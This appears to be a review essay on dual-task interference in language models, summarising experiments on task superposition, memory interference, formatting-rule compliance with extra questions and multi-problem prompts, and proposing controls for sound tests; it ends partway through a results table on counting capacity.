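Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) showed in *Everything Everywhere All at Once* that a single forward pass can contain signs of several tasks. They mixed examples of different tasks in one prompt and looked at the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. In one prompt, some examples gave the sum of two numbers in digits and others gave it in English, French or Spanish. For a new sum, Llama 3 70B assigned the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22. Xiong and colleagues call this task superposition. It also appeared in a small model they had trained on only one task per prompt. Larger models could usually handle more tasks.

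A task corresponds roughly to a direction in a language model's activations, called a task vector. When a prompt mixed examples of different tasks, the vector lay between the vectors for the individual tasks. Inserting a blend of two task vectors into Llama 3 8B also made it assign probability to the answers for both tasks, though less cleanly than a mixed prompt did.

This is weaker evidence of multitasking than it may seem. All the tasks used the same input and competed for the same output, so the model could give only one answer. Once it had written the first token, it usually continued with a single task, which Xiong and colleagues call generation collapse. In a dual-task experiment, by contrast, the model has to complete both tasks, usually with different inputs.

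Later work supports a more modest interpretation, that a mixture of task vectors can represent uncertainty about which one task applies. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on sequences such as die rolls, where each sequence came from one of several loaded dice. The model's internal state was a weighted mixture of the vectors for the different dice. Each die's weight approximated its probability given the rolls so far, and the weight became concentrated on the correct die as the sequence grew.

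In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how a model builds such a vector from the examples in its prompt. The examples' contributions added up almost linearly. When some examples fitted more than one rule, attention gave more weight to the unambiguous ones. Two task signals can therefore coexist in a model, and attention helps determine which is stronger. Neither study measured how accuracy changes when a model has to do both tasks.

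### The single stream of output

Two tasks that need written work have to take turns in a model's output, much as two responses take turns at the bottleneck in people. The resemblance is closer because of generation collapse, in which several answers are available until the model commits to one.

But waiting affects the two differently. A delay of 150 milliseconds shows up directly in a person's response time, whereas a model that answers the second question later need not answer it worse. Accuracy suffers if the tokens run out. If the tasks need T₁ and T₂ tokens and the limit is B, then:

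shortfall = max(0, T₁ + T₂ − B)

If the limit is 30,000 tokens and each task needs 20,000, the model can finish either task alone, but doing both would take 10,000 tokens more than the limit allows. Performance will probably drop on whichever task comes last, and a higher limit should prevent the drop. The domain of the tasks matters only if it changes how many tokens they need. Two tasks of the same kind might even need fewer tokens if the model can reuse some of its work.

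Such limits matter in practice. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a card-sorting test that takes people seconds per card. The models often failed to finish reasoning within 30,000 tokens. An experimenter who counts unfinished answers as wrong could easily mistake this for a memory failure.

The output stream can also reduce interference, because a model that writes down an intermediate result can read it later instead of recomputing it. Experiments should therefore vary whether the model may write reasoning tokens, and record how many it uses.

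### Learned priority

A model may also neglect a task that it has enough capacity to do. Training that rewards helpful answers may teach it to put the explicit request first and treat a task mentioned in passing as optional. The resulting drop in dual-task performance would look the same in a table of scores as one caused by limited capacity.

Xiong and colleagues found a hint of such preferences. Their prompts had twenty examples of each task, yet Llama 3 70B favored giving sums in digits, and GPT-3.5 strongly favored naming a country's capital over naming its continent or capitalizing its name. However, the models could give only one answer, so this shows a preference between alternatives, not neglect of a task they could also have done.

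Changing the instructions is a better test. If adding one sentence stating that both tasks are required brings both scores back to their single-task levels, the model already had enough capacity for both. If emphasizing one task improves it but worsens the other, the model is moving along the kind of trade-off curve that Sperling and Dosher describe, and the tasks probably do compete. If learned priority explains the interference, scores should drop no further for same-domain pairs than for other pairs, unless the model is more likely to treat a second task of the same kind as optional.

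### What happens when similar information piles up

Several studies have adapted human memory tests for language models. Most do not include a second task, but they show which kinds of load impair performance.

One kind is proactive interference, in which older information disrupts memory for newer information. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art" or "tools", then asked for the last value of each. Each category received between 3 and 400 values. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, and most errors were earlier values of the same category. Most medium-sized models began with perfect scores and fell to zero at 400 updates.

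More updates also make the prompt longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version with a fixed stream length. Each of the 46 categories received 125 or 350 values, and Wang and Sun varied how many categories the model had to track and report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two categories and below 5% with all 46.

The drop came from the number of categories the model had to track. Simple dilution does not explain it, because each category had just as many outdated values when the model tracked two as when it tracked 46. The experiment resembles a dual-task experiment with many tasks of the same kind, although the longer list of answers may have caused some of the errors. It cannot measure same-domain interference because it has no cross-domain condition, in which the model would track categories and do an unrelated task.

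Wang and Sun then told the models to forget the earlier values of a category. This raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points at 100 updates, and errors began to cluster around the values just before that instruction. The researchers got much better results by inserting a fake exchange in which the user asked for the current values, the model appeared to answer, and the user announced a new list. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45.

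The old values were still in the context, so the model had no more room than before. It probably treated them as part of a finished task. The limit therefore seems to be at least partly a learned habit of handling conversations, even though a direct instruction was not enough to change it.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, compared proactive interference with its opposite, retroactive interference, in which newer information disrupts memory for older information. They gave 39 models streams like Wang and Sun's and asked for either the first or the last value in each category, using the same input for both questions.

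| Values per category | Average accuracy for first value | Average accuracy for last value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 94% |
| 300 | 25% | 3% |

Every model had a lower overall score for the last value than for the first. In comparable experiments, people usually lose the older information instead. The gap varied greatly between models. On a scale with a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 for first values and 22.0 for last values, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 and 170.3. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that attention in transformers favors early tokens. If so, Opus 4.5's similar scores indicate that design or training can largely correct the bias. This is a good reason to vary the order of the two tasks in the prompt in dual-task experiments, since order alone could lower performance on one of them.

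The two studies also disagree about model size and invented values. Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted proactive interference better, but Chattaraj and Raj found no reliable relationship. Chattaraj and Raj's sample had more models that use only some of their parameters for each token, and the sizes of many commercial models are estimates. Wang and Sun saw invented values increase under heavy loads, but such values made up only 0.2% of Chattaraj and Raj's last-value errors. In 42.5% of those errors the model gave no value at all, so their scores may partly measure failure to complete a list of 46 answers.

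### Why a long context is not a large working memory

In both studies, the length of a model's context window did not predict how well it resisted interference, so a window of a million tokens does not necessarily mean a large working memory. A context works more like a written record than a memory. Nothing in it fades, but the model has to find the right entry each time, recognize which entries are out of date, and combine what it finds with whatever else it is doing.

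The classic working-memory tests show the same distinction. De Langis and colleagues gave these tests to six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using thirty versions of the prompts.

| Test | Models | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% |
| Repeat 15 digits in reverse | 0–83% | 0% |
| Recall items while checking equations | 92–99% | 53% |
| Recall words while judging sentences | 66–98% | 48% |
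| Say whether a letter matches the one three steps back | 67–85% | 75% |

People can typically repeat about seven digits, or five in reverse. The models copied 50 digits almost perfectly but made many errors when reversing just 15, so manipulating digits was harder for them than storing digits.

Checking equations while remembering items is a dual task, and it seemed to cause the models little difficulty. The items stayed in the context while the models worked on the equations, so the models didn't need to rehearse them as people do. But the scores count only the items recalled, so the models may have done worse on the equations without the scores showing it.

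Models did much worse on tests of control. In the flanker test, they had to classify the middle letter of a string and ignore the letters around it. When the surrounding letters called for the opposite response, the models' accuracy was 40% to 60%, compared with 93% to 96% for people. In the card-sorting test, models had to work out a rule from feedback and notice when it changed. With instructions like those given to people, the text-only models sorted 12% to 32% of the cards correctly, compared with 77% for healthy adults.

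Reasoning raised accuracy on the difficult flanker trials from 47% to 91% for a version of Llama 3.1 8B, but it improved card sorting little or not at all. These models are all small and several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current systems. The contrast between copying and control is still useful, because a model can fail at a second task even when every word it needs is in its context.

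### What each explanation predicts

These explanations can all be true at once, and some results fit more than one. An experimenter can distinguish them by looking at when the interference appears and what removes it.

| Source of the cost | When it should appear | More cost for same-domain pairs? | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention over the context | When there is a lot of text, or text that is easy to mistake for the target, even without a second task | Yes, if the materials are easy to confuse | Removing the distracting text |
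| Shared representations | When one forward pass has to serve both tasks | Yes | Training on both tasks together, or doing them in separate passes |
| Single stream of output | When both tasks together need more tokens than the limit allows | No | A higher token limit |
| Learned priority | When one task seems less important or optional | Not usually | Clearer instructions or different training |

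## Does a second task lower a model's accuracy on both?

Language models usually do worse on the task being scored when researchers add a second task to the prompt. There is much less evidence that performance drops on both tasks at once. One experiment reports losses on both, but its most striking result is weak evidence that the tasks compete.

### Formatting rules with extra questions

For *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, the study of formatting rules, Avni Mittal started with 90 prompts, six for each of 15 types of rule, from IFEval, a public test of instruction following. In each prompt, a user requests writing that follows a rule, such as using only capital letters, avoiding commas, including exactly three bullet points or ending with a particular phrase.

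For the dual-task condition, Mittal appended a second task: a trivia question, a multiple-choice exam question, a news article to summarize, or a set of one, three or five school math problems. Software then checked whether the reply obeyed the rule. The whole study used three models and more than 8,000 prompts. The table shows how often each model obeyed the rule.

| Added to the writing prompt | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
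|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0% | 77.4% | 86.2% |
| One math problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three math problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Five math problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| Article to summarize | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

Compliance fell in every combination. The largest drop was o4-mini's, from 86.1% to 66.7% with five math problems, which is a dual-task cost of 23% relative to the starting rate. This estimate is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 54% to 80%, and the drop is not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07). The evidence is much stronger for DeepSeek's smaller drops of 6 to 12 points with a single added question (p < 0.001).

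Adding more work did not always make the models break the rule more often. DeepSeek and Llama followed it more often with three math problems than with one, and DeepSeek followed it less often with a single multiple-choice question than with three math problems.

The type of rule seems to matter more. When Mittal added one math problem, DeepSeek's compliance with rules about how the reply must end fell by 50 percentage points, and so did Llama's compliance with a rule to answer in JSON, a data format. The models mostly kept following rules against commas or certain words. Mittal tested each rule on only six prompts, so these figures are rough. Mittal compares the pattern to prospective memory in people, which is remembering to do something later. A ban on commas applies to every word the model writes, but the model has to carry out a rule about the ending after writing hundreds of words.

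### Did the models forget the rule?

The added request can also change what a rule seems to cover. In one prompt, the user asks for a rap about Alexander the Great that ends with "Peace!" and has no words after it. Mittal added a request to summarize a news article. o4-mini ended the rap with "Peace!" and wrote the summary below it, which the checker counted as a failure. The model could have put the summary first, but it did end the rap as instructed.

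In another case, the user asked for exactly three names for a dog as bullet points, plus the answer to a math problem about balloons. o4-mini listed three names, then wrote its arithmetic as four more bullet points. The response failed because the checker counted all seven bullet points.

Other failures are harder to excuse. For example, when told not to use commas in its response, DeepSeek rewrote a sentence without any but then used two in the math.

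Mittal read all 187 replies in which a model answered the added question correctly but broke a rule that it had obeyed without the question. In 169 of them, the model obeyed the rule in only part of the reply, by the paper's own classification. The models mostly applied the rule to the writing task it came with and dropped it when they answered the added question. That may be a failure to keep applying the rule, as Mittal argues, or a reasonable reading of what the user meant. An experimenter could tell these apart only by stating in every prompt that the rule also covers the answer to the added question.

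### What the reminder changed

Mittal also tried a prompt that makes the rule more prominent. The rule comes first, under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", followed by the question and a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. With this prompt, compliance was 90% to 100% in every condition. Compared with the ordinary dual-task prompt, compliance was higher by an average of 18 points for o4-mini, 17 for DeepSeek and 13 for Llama.

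But the new prompt also leaves out the original task of writing a rap or an essay before answering, so the reply has only one part and the rule obviously covers it. Replies to the trivia questions averaged 248 tokens with the reminder prompt and 558 with the ordinary one. The improvement could come from the reminder, the prominent heading, the shorter reply or the missing task.

A smaller experiment in the same paper tests the closing reminder separately. Mittal gave the models a topic to write about, one to five rules, and up to three math problems, with or without a final sentence reminding them of the rules. The reminder raised compliance by an average of only 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek, and in some conditions compliance fell. With two rules and three math problems, o4-mini followed both rules in 95% of replies without the reminder and 75% with it, a difference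 of two replies, since each condition had about ten prompts. Compliance was often close to 100% already, which left little room for improvement, but the experiment still gives no reason to attribute most of the earlier gain to the reminder.

In the same experiment, with five rules throughout, adding three math problems cut o4-mini's compliance from 55% to 32.5% and Llama's from 95% to 75%, while DeepSeek's stayed at 65%. Keeping the number of rules fixed makes the effect of the math easier to isolate. A reply counts as a success only if it obeys every rule, so adding rules can lower compliance even if they don't compete. For example, a model that obeys each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, will obey all five only 59% of the time.

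*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gave ten models up to ten instructions for a piece of writing or up to six for a piece of code. Performance fell steadily as the number of instructions grew, and that number alone predicted performance to within about 10%. As with other tests that use many instructions, a reader cannot tell how much of the decline is interference without knowing how often the models would have followed each instruction by itself.

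### Did the rule make the answers worse?

Mittal measured accuracy on the questions with and without a rule. Where the table has two figures, the first is the accuracy without a rule.

| Question | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 88.8% → 88.9% | 92.2% → 91.5% | 91.1% → 90.7% |
| Multiple choice | 82.2% → 76.5% | 77.8% → 68.4% | 81.1% → 71.3% |
| One math problem | 93.3% → 85.9% | 87.8% → 84.4% | 94.4% → 83.3% |
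| Three math problems with a rule | 26.7% | 76.7% | 64.4% |
| Five math problems with a rule | 53.7% | 77.8% | 61.1% |

The rule barely changed accuracy on trivia, but it lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points on multiple-choice questions and by 3 to 11 points on single math problems.

o4-mini's fall from 93% to 27% mixes the effect of the rule with that of two extra problems. Mittal did not test three problems without a rule, but another study comes close to supplying the missing figure. Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *REST*, put several problems from the same math benchmark into one prompt, without Mittal's formatting rules. o4-mini scored 93.7% on single problems, 93.3% with three at a time and 93.1% with twelve. Three school math problems are clearly not too many for this model.

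With five problems, o4-mini scored twice as high as it did with three. If the low score with three came from a limit on capacity, the score with five should have been at least as low, so something in the test itself is a more likely cause. Some replies may have been cut off, since Mittal capped them at 2,048 tokens, whereas Pan and colleagues allowed 32,000. But cut-offs can't fully explain the low score, because o4-mini obeyed the rule in 95.6% of the three-problem replies, and a reply that stops halfway would break many of the rules. The scoring is a more likely cause, because the software takes the last number in the reply as the answer, which suits one problem better than three.

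Scoring may also inflate the smaller losses. The software marks a multiple-choice answer by looking for a capital letter from A to D, but one of the 15 rules requires a reply entirely in lowercase. If the software missed every correct answer under that rule, accuracy would appear to fall by about five points, which is most of o4-mini's loss.

These accuracy figures come from the reminder prompts, in which the models followed the rules more often than in the original writing task, while the losses in compliance come from the ordinary prompts. The two tables therefore do not show the same prompts lowering both scores. They support only the narrower conclusion that an extra question makes models follow a rule less consistently, and that a rule may lower accuracy by a few points on questions that need some reasoning.

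### Sentences mixed with sums

A second task also adds text to the prompt, and the extra text can lower accuracy by itself. Emura and Sugawara (2026) separated this effect from that of the second task itself in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*. Their models read a sentence such as "The cocktail blended the bartender" and then answered whether the bartender blended the cocktail. The correct answer is no, but a reader who relies on what usually happens will say yes.

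The experiment had three conditions. In the single condition, the model read the sentence by itself. In the noisy condition, the researchers inserted pieces of sums between the words, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =", and told the model to ignore them. In the dual condition, the model saw the same text but had to solve the sums before it answered the question, so a difference between the noisy and dual conditions comes from having to do the sums.

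Emura and Sugawara were mainly interested in whether the second task makes readers rely more on plausibility. They measured this with the gap between accuracy on plausible and implausible sentences:

added reliance on plausibility = (plausible − implausible, dual) − (plausible − implausible, noisy)

They also ran the experiment on people, with single-digit sums. Of 33 participants, 14 did well enough to be included. Their average accuracy was:

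| Sentence | Single | Noisy | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 95% | 88% | 82% |
| Implausible | 92% | 84% | 75% |

The gap grew from about 3.5 points in the noisy condition to 6.4 in the dual condition, an increase of about 3 points in reliance on plausibility. Emura and Sugawara's sample was too small to test whether this increase was more than chance. About half of the total loss occurred even when people only had to ignore the sums, so comparing only the single and dual conditions would have overstated the effect of the second task by a factor of about two.

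GPT-4o became less accurate on implausible sentences when it had to solve sums, in four of the six sentence types. o3-mini and o4-mini also became less accurate, but their accuracy was close to 100% throughout, so the effect was tiny. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 lost accuracy in the noisy condition, where the sums appeared but didn't have to be solved, and solving them made no clear further difference. Without that condition, the second task would have seemed to lower accuracy in all seven models.

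The division is not complete, because when the correct answer was yes, all seven models showed a larger gap between plausible and implausible sentences in the dual condition. It is also unclear why GPT-4.1 differs from GPT-4o, a closely related model.

The errors suggest a change in how GPT-4o and the two smaller reasoning models read. These models made the most mistakes on sentences like "The chef sent the friend to the gift", which seems sensible if you notice only the words chef, sent, friend and gift. GPT-4o had the same trouble with passive sentences. Errors were most common with 30-digit sums.

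The experiment does not show whether the sentences lowered accuracy on the arithmetic, because the models never solved the sums without the sentences and Emura and Sugawara discarded every trial with a wrong sum. They discarded these trials to make sure that the models had not skipped the second task, but doing so may also distort the result for sentences. If a model favors the sums in some trials and the sentence in others, discarding trials with wrong sums removes many of those in which it favored the sentence. The remaining trials would then overstate how much the sums reduced comprehension.

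The dual condition also puts more text between the sentence and the answer than the noisy condition does, because the model writes out the answers to the sums before it gets to the question. An experimenter could check whether the extra text affects accuracy by having the model copy the sums without solving them.

### Several problems in one prompt

Giving a model several tasks at once can also raise its accuracy. Son, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Inference*, tested models on tasks with two or three related parts. GPT-4 got every part right in 42.9% of cases when it received all the parts together, compared with 30.8% when it received them one at a time. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 18.0% and 8.7%.

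The later parts seem to have given the models clues about the earlier ones. Son and colleagues examined 107 cases that GPT-4 solved only when it received all the parts together. In a quarter of them, it had given no answer when it received the parts separately. A follow-up question implies that the first question has an answer, which may be enough to make the model choose one. But 58% of the cases showed no clear pattern.

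These results are consistent with the losses in other experiments, because the parts were related and so were not a dual task in Sperling and Dosher's sense. When Son and colleagues used less closely related tasks, such as translating and summarizing, GPT-4's score for overlap with a reference text fell from 0.47 to 0.39 on the first part. Its final score barely changed, from 0.39 to 0.38.

Pan and colleagues used separate problems and found a loss, provided that the problems were hard. They tested 34 models on seven benchmarks. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult high school math competition, accuracy fell as follows:

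| Problems per prompt | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.7% | 73.3% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 31.3% | 42.7% |

*REST* put each problem in every position equally often and scored all the answers, which makes it the best evidence among these studies that giving a model several tasks at once can lower its average score across them. But the loss was uneven, with models more accurate on earlier problems. They also did better when the easy ones came first.

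This happened partly because some of the weaker models spent so many reasoning tokens on the first problem that they had few left for the rest. Training can change this. Two small models both scored 83.4% on single problems from another math benchmark, MATH500. With nine problems per prompt, the one trained to reason briefly scored 67%, and the other scored 22%.

A shortage of tokens is not the only cause. Pan and colleagues raised the limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens for two open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the models' scores hardly changed. They did not report this check for o4-mini or the full DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's errors were often omissions, in which it answered the first problem but not the second, despite instructions to answer both. These omissions could reflect a learned habit of answering one question per reply, so they don't show that the model couldn't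 solve the second problem.

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with newer models and a limit of 128,000 tokens. They gave the models a series of unrelated AIME problems but scored only the last. Five open models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters became less accurate on the last problem as the series grew. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus held up better, although the researchers tested them only on single problems and series of four. The large losses found in 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026.

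Golikov and colleagues attribute the decline to attention dilution. In three of the open models, while the model solved the fourth problem, 10% to 16.5% of attention in the middle and later layers went to the first three problems and the model's work on them. This doesn't establish that attention to irrelevant text caused the errors. The explanation would be more convincing if attention to the earlier problems were higher in failed solutions than in successful ones. The last problem also always came after the most text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of solving more problems from the effect of a longer context.

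### What a sound test needs

Four controls would remove most of the doubts about these experiments.

- A matched-length control, such as Emura and Sugawara's noisy condition or Dai and Fan's prompt with an already solved grid. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) shows why it matters. Instructions to reason in a fixed format led a model to the right answer every time when used alone, but only 0% to 30% of the time inside a long prompt from a real product. The extra instructions or the extra text could be responsible.
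- Matched baselines. The model should do each task alone with the same number of problems, wording, token limit and scoring method as in the dual-task condition. A rule must also cover the same part of the reply in both.
- Scores for both tasks on every trial. If the experimenter discards trials with errors on one task, its cost disappears and the cost to the other may change. Omitted answers should count as failures, but in a separate category from wrong ones.
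- A varied order of answers. Half of the prompts should require the answer to one task first, and half the answer to the other. Otherwise a loss on the later task may simply come from its position.

Mittal's experiment with three math problems could be repaired by using three sets of prompts. The first would contain three problems and a rule, with a note that the rule does not apply, to measure math accuracy alone. In the second, the rule would apply but the model would only copy out three worked solutions, to measure compliance alone. In the third, the model would solve the problems and obey the rule throughout the reply. The prompts and replies would all be about the same length, so the experimenter could fairly calculate how much combining the tasks lowers math accuracy and compliance. A formatting rule has no separate answer to move, but the rule itself could come before the problems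 in half of the prompts and after them in the other half.

Adding tasks lowers some models' performance much more than others', so testing one model is not enough. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* describes a test that gradually combined six language tasks in one prompt. Qwen3 4B's performance fell by 3.7%, while that of Gemma 3 4B, which is about the same size, fell by 38.8%.

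## Do tasks of the same kind interfere more in language models?

There is little evidence so far that tasks of the same kind interfere more in language models. The only experiment that compares same-kind and different-kind pairs found slightly more interference between tasks of the same kind, but the difference could easily be chance. In the most carefully controlled experiment, the second task that most reduced a model's ability to count was the one least like counting. Models do get confused, sometimes badly, by text that resembles what they are looking for, but this happens even when all they have to do with that text is ignore it.

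### What would count as evidence

Suppose a model's main task is either to solve math problems or to follow a chain of verbal statements. In the same reply, it must also either multiply two numbers or repeat three words it was told to remember. If tasks of the same kind interfere more, performance should drop more with the multiplication on the math problems and more with the remembered words on the verbal chains.

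Both conditions have to hold, because multiplying might simply be the harder second task. The crossover formula for people applies here too, with numerical tasks in place of spatial ones.

### Three second tasks crossed with three primary tasks

Gupta and colleagues come closest to this design in CogLoadBench, a benchmark they used to study how a question's presentation affects the answer. It has three kinds of primary task. In the math problems, someone gains and loses objects over several steps. The verbal chains link made-up names, as in "Wigaha undergoes recrystallization to become Huna", and the model has to identify the name the chain began with. The analogies show pairs of codes that follow a hidden rule, such as adding an exclamation mark, and the model has to apply the rule to a new code.

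In the dual-task conditions, the prompt begins with a second task. The model has to remember a sequence such as TIGER, RED, JULY, count how often the word "the" appears, or compute a product such as 34 × 26 without writing out the steps. It reports the result in an extra field of its answer. Gupta and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 200 problems of each kind. These are the average accuracies:

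| Primary task | No second task | Remembering words | Counting "the" | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Verbal chains | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Analogies | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

Math problems and verbal chains, with multiplying and remembering words as the second tasks, make up a two-by-two crossover. Multiplying costs 3.2 percentage points on math and 2.9 on chains. Remembering words costs −0.2 points on math, a tiny gain, and 1.3 on chains. So:

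same-domain interference = ½ × [(3.2 − (−0.2)) + (1.3 − 2.9)] = ½ × [3.4 − 1.6] = 0.9 points

Together, the two matched pairs lowered accuracy by 1.8 points more than the two mismatched pairs. The four accuracies used to calculate this difference have standard errors of 0.8 to 1.1 points. If they were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.0 points, larger than the difference itself. The true standard error is probably somewhat smaller, because the models solved the same problems in every condition, but 1.8 points would still be weak evidence.

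The second bracket is also negative, which means that multiplying harmed the verbal chains more than remembering words did. One would expect this if multiplying were just the harder second task.

### No single model shows the pattern

No individual model's results contain a clear crossover, so the averages aren't hiding one. The first column of figures below shows how much more the model loses on math when it also multiplies than when it also remembers words. The second shows how much more it loses on chains when it also remembers words than when it also multiplies. If tasks in the same domain interfere more, both figures should be positive.

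| Model | Math | Chains | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 6.0 | −6.5 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.0 | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 5.5 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

In the two smallest Qwen models, multiplying interfered with both primary tasks more than remembering words did, by similar amounts. In Gemma, remembering words interfered slightly more with both. Most of the average excess comes from Qwen3 14B, and without that model the sum falls from 1.8 to 0.9 points.

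Llama also distorts the averages. Its accuracy on math rose from 58.5% to 73.0% when it also had to remember words, and to 70.0% when it also had to multiply. A second task can't give a model more capacity, so the new instructions probably changed how Llama wrote its answers. Without Llama, remembering words lowers average math accuracy by 3.4 points instead of raising it by 0.2, and multiplying lowers it by 6.9 points. The crossover sum is 1.6 points without Llama, almost the same as with it.

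The result depends on which second task represents the numerical domain. Counting "the" lowered scores by 6.1 points on math and 2.4 on chains, and using it in place of multiplying raises the sum from 1.8 to 5.2 points. But Llama's own sum is 14 points, because its math improved a lot when it remembered words and got slightly worse when it counted. The other four models average 3.0. Counting a word throughout a text is also at least partly verbal, so it isn't obvious that this pairing is a better test.

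### Were the models really doing two things at once?

These second tasks were probably too light to reveal much. The three words stay in the prompt, so the model can copy them at the end without holding anything in memory. The model is also told to give the product at the end, so it can finish the math problem before multiplying. The theory of shared representations predicts little interference in that case, because no single forward pass has to handle both tasks.

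The instructions also conflict. The standard prompt tells the model to answer only the question at the end and ignore any earlier ones, but the second task comes before everything else, so a model might reasonably skip it. Since Gupta and colleagues scored only the primary task, interference could also have affected the multiplying or the remembering without appearing in the results.

The models got 97% of the chains right without a second task, which leaves little room to detect differences. The analogies were much harder, and accuracy on them fell more, but it fell by almost the same amount when the second task was remembering words (6.5 points) as when it was multiplying (6.4 points). If anything, this suggests that the difficulty of the primary task matters more than its kind.

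The experiment therefore provides some evidence against a large effect when the second task is light, but much less evidence about demanding second tasks. People also showed little interference from a three-digit memory load.

### Extra questions cost more than a summary

A second experiment in the same paper used stronger models and seems to give more support to same-domain interference. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models answered a question about a legal contract or a scientific paper, with four unrelated excerpts or papers in the same prompt. In one condition, the models also had to summarize the unrelated material, and in another they had to answer questions about it. Gupta and colleagues scored the main answer from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference answer.

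Extra questions did more damage than a summary for every model and both kinds of document:

| Model | Contracts: summary | Contracts: questions | Papers: summary | Papers: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −2.4 | −5.1 | −3.2 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2.6 | −8.3 | −2.4 | −7.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | −6.5 | −17.8 | −1.5 | −5.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | −1.2 | −17.4 | −1.9 | −6.3 |

Same-domain interference predicts this result, since the main task is also to answer a question. But a full crossover test would also include summarizing as the main task, where a second summary should hurt performance more than extra questions do. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that extra questions are just harder. They also require several separate answers, which a model can mix up or write in a different style, and both would reduce the overlap with the reference.

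### What the load score measures

Gupta and colleagues also tried to measure load inside the model, before it writes anything. A working measure could detect interference that doesn't show up in accuracy, for instance on tasks that models almost always get right.

Gupta and colleagues compute their Extraneous Load Score from 30 measurements of a model's internal activations as it processes the prompt. The measurements cover how strong the activations are, how widely they are spread, how much they change from layer to layer, and how closely the representation of the context matches that of the question. For each language model, the researchers trained a small neural network on these measurements to tell an easy presentation of a problem from a harder presentation of the same problem. The network outputs the score, a number between 0 and 1.

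On new problems, prompts with a second task got a higher score than prompts without one in 99.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance (AUC = 0.999). The score measured more than difficulty, since harder math problems lowered accuracy by 16.9 points but changed the score by only 6% of the usual gap between low and high load.

However, the score may detect that a prompt contains a second task without measuring how much that task burdens the model. Gupta and colleagues tested this by leaving all second tasks out of the training data and training only on other kinds of load, such as irrelevant text and shuffled sentences. The AUC for second tasks fell to 0.458, about chance. It rose to 0.971 after they added just four pairs of examples with and without a second task. If the score measured a general quantity that every kind of load increases, it should have worked for second tasks without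 any examples of them in training. Instead, it seems to detect a pattern inside the model that is particular to prompts with a second task.

Gupta and colleagues made a second version that predicts the loss of accuracy, which puts different loads on one scale. It ranked pairs of conditions correctly 86.8% of the time. But they fitted it to the accuracy losses under those same conditions, so it is not independent evidence that matched pairs are more demanding.

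They also used the score to change the model's behavior, by suppressing the direction in its activations that predicts higher load. This raised the overlap score by an average of 0.42 points. For Qwen3 14B, extra questions about contracts had lowered the overlap score by nearly 18 points, and suppressing the direction raised it by about 1.4 points, with a standard error of 1.0, so the direction does not explain most of the loss.

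### Counting while doing something else

In their counting experiment, Dai and Fan used more demanding second tasks and scored both answers. They measured counting capacity, the length up to which a model gives the exact count more than half the time.

The second tasks differ in how much they resemble counting. In the most similar one, the model counts how often a digit appears in a row of mixed digits. The rule tasks are less similar. In these, the model applies a rule to a row or grid (for example, recoloring all the cells of one digit) and reports how many cells of a given digit the result would contain. The pointer chain is the least similar, because the model only follows links from word to word and reports the number at the end.

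Dai and Fan first ran each combination once. The row rule appeared to cut counting capacity by 36% in Gemini 3.7 Flash and by 28% in Claude Sonnet 5. This looked like good evidence for interference between similar tasks. They then repeated five of the conditions, along with counting alone, five times each:

| Second task | Gemini 3.7 Flash: capacity | Gemini: accuracy on second task | Claude Sonnet 5: capacity | Claude: accuracy on second task |
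|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 357 | – | 95 | – |
| Grid with the answer printed (control) | 0.91 | 100% | 0.93 | 100% |
| Reading question (control) | 1.03 | 100% | 0.90 | 100% |
| Pointer chain | 0.93 | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| Row rule | 1.08 | 89% | 0.92 | 91% |
| Grid rule | 0.81 | 92% | 0.89 | 65% |
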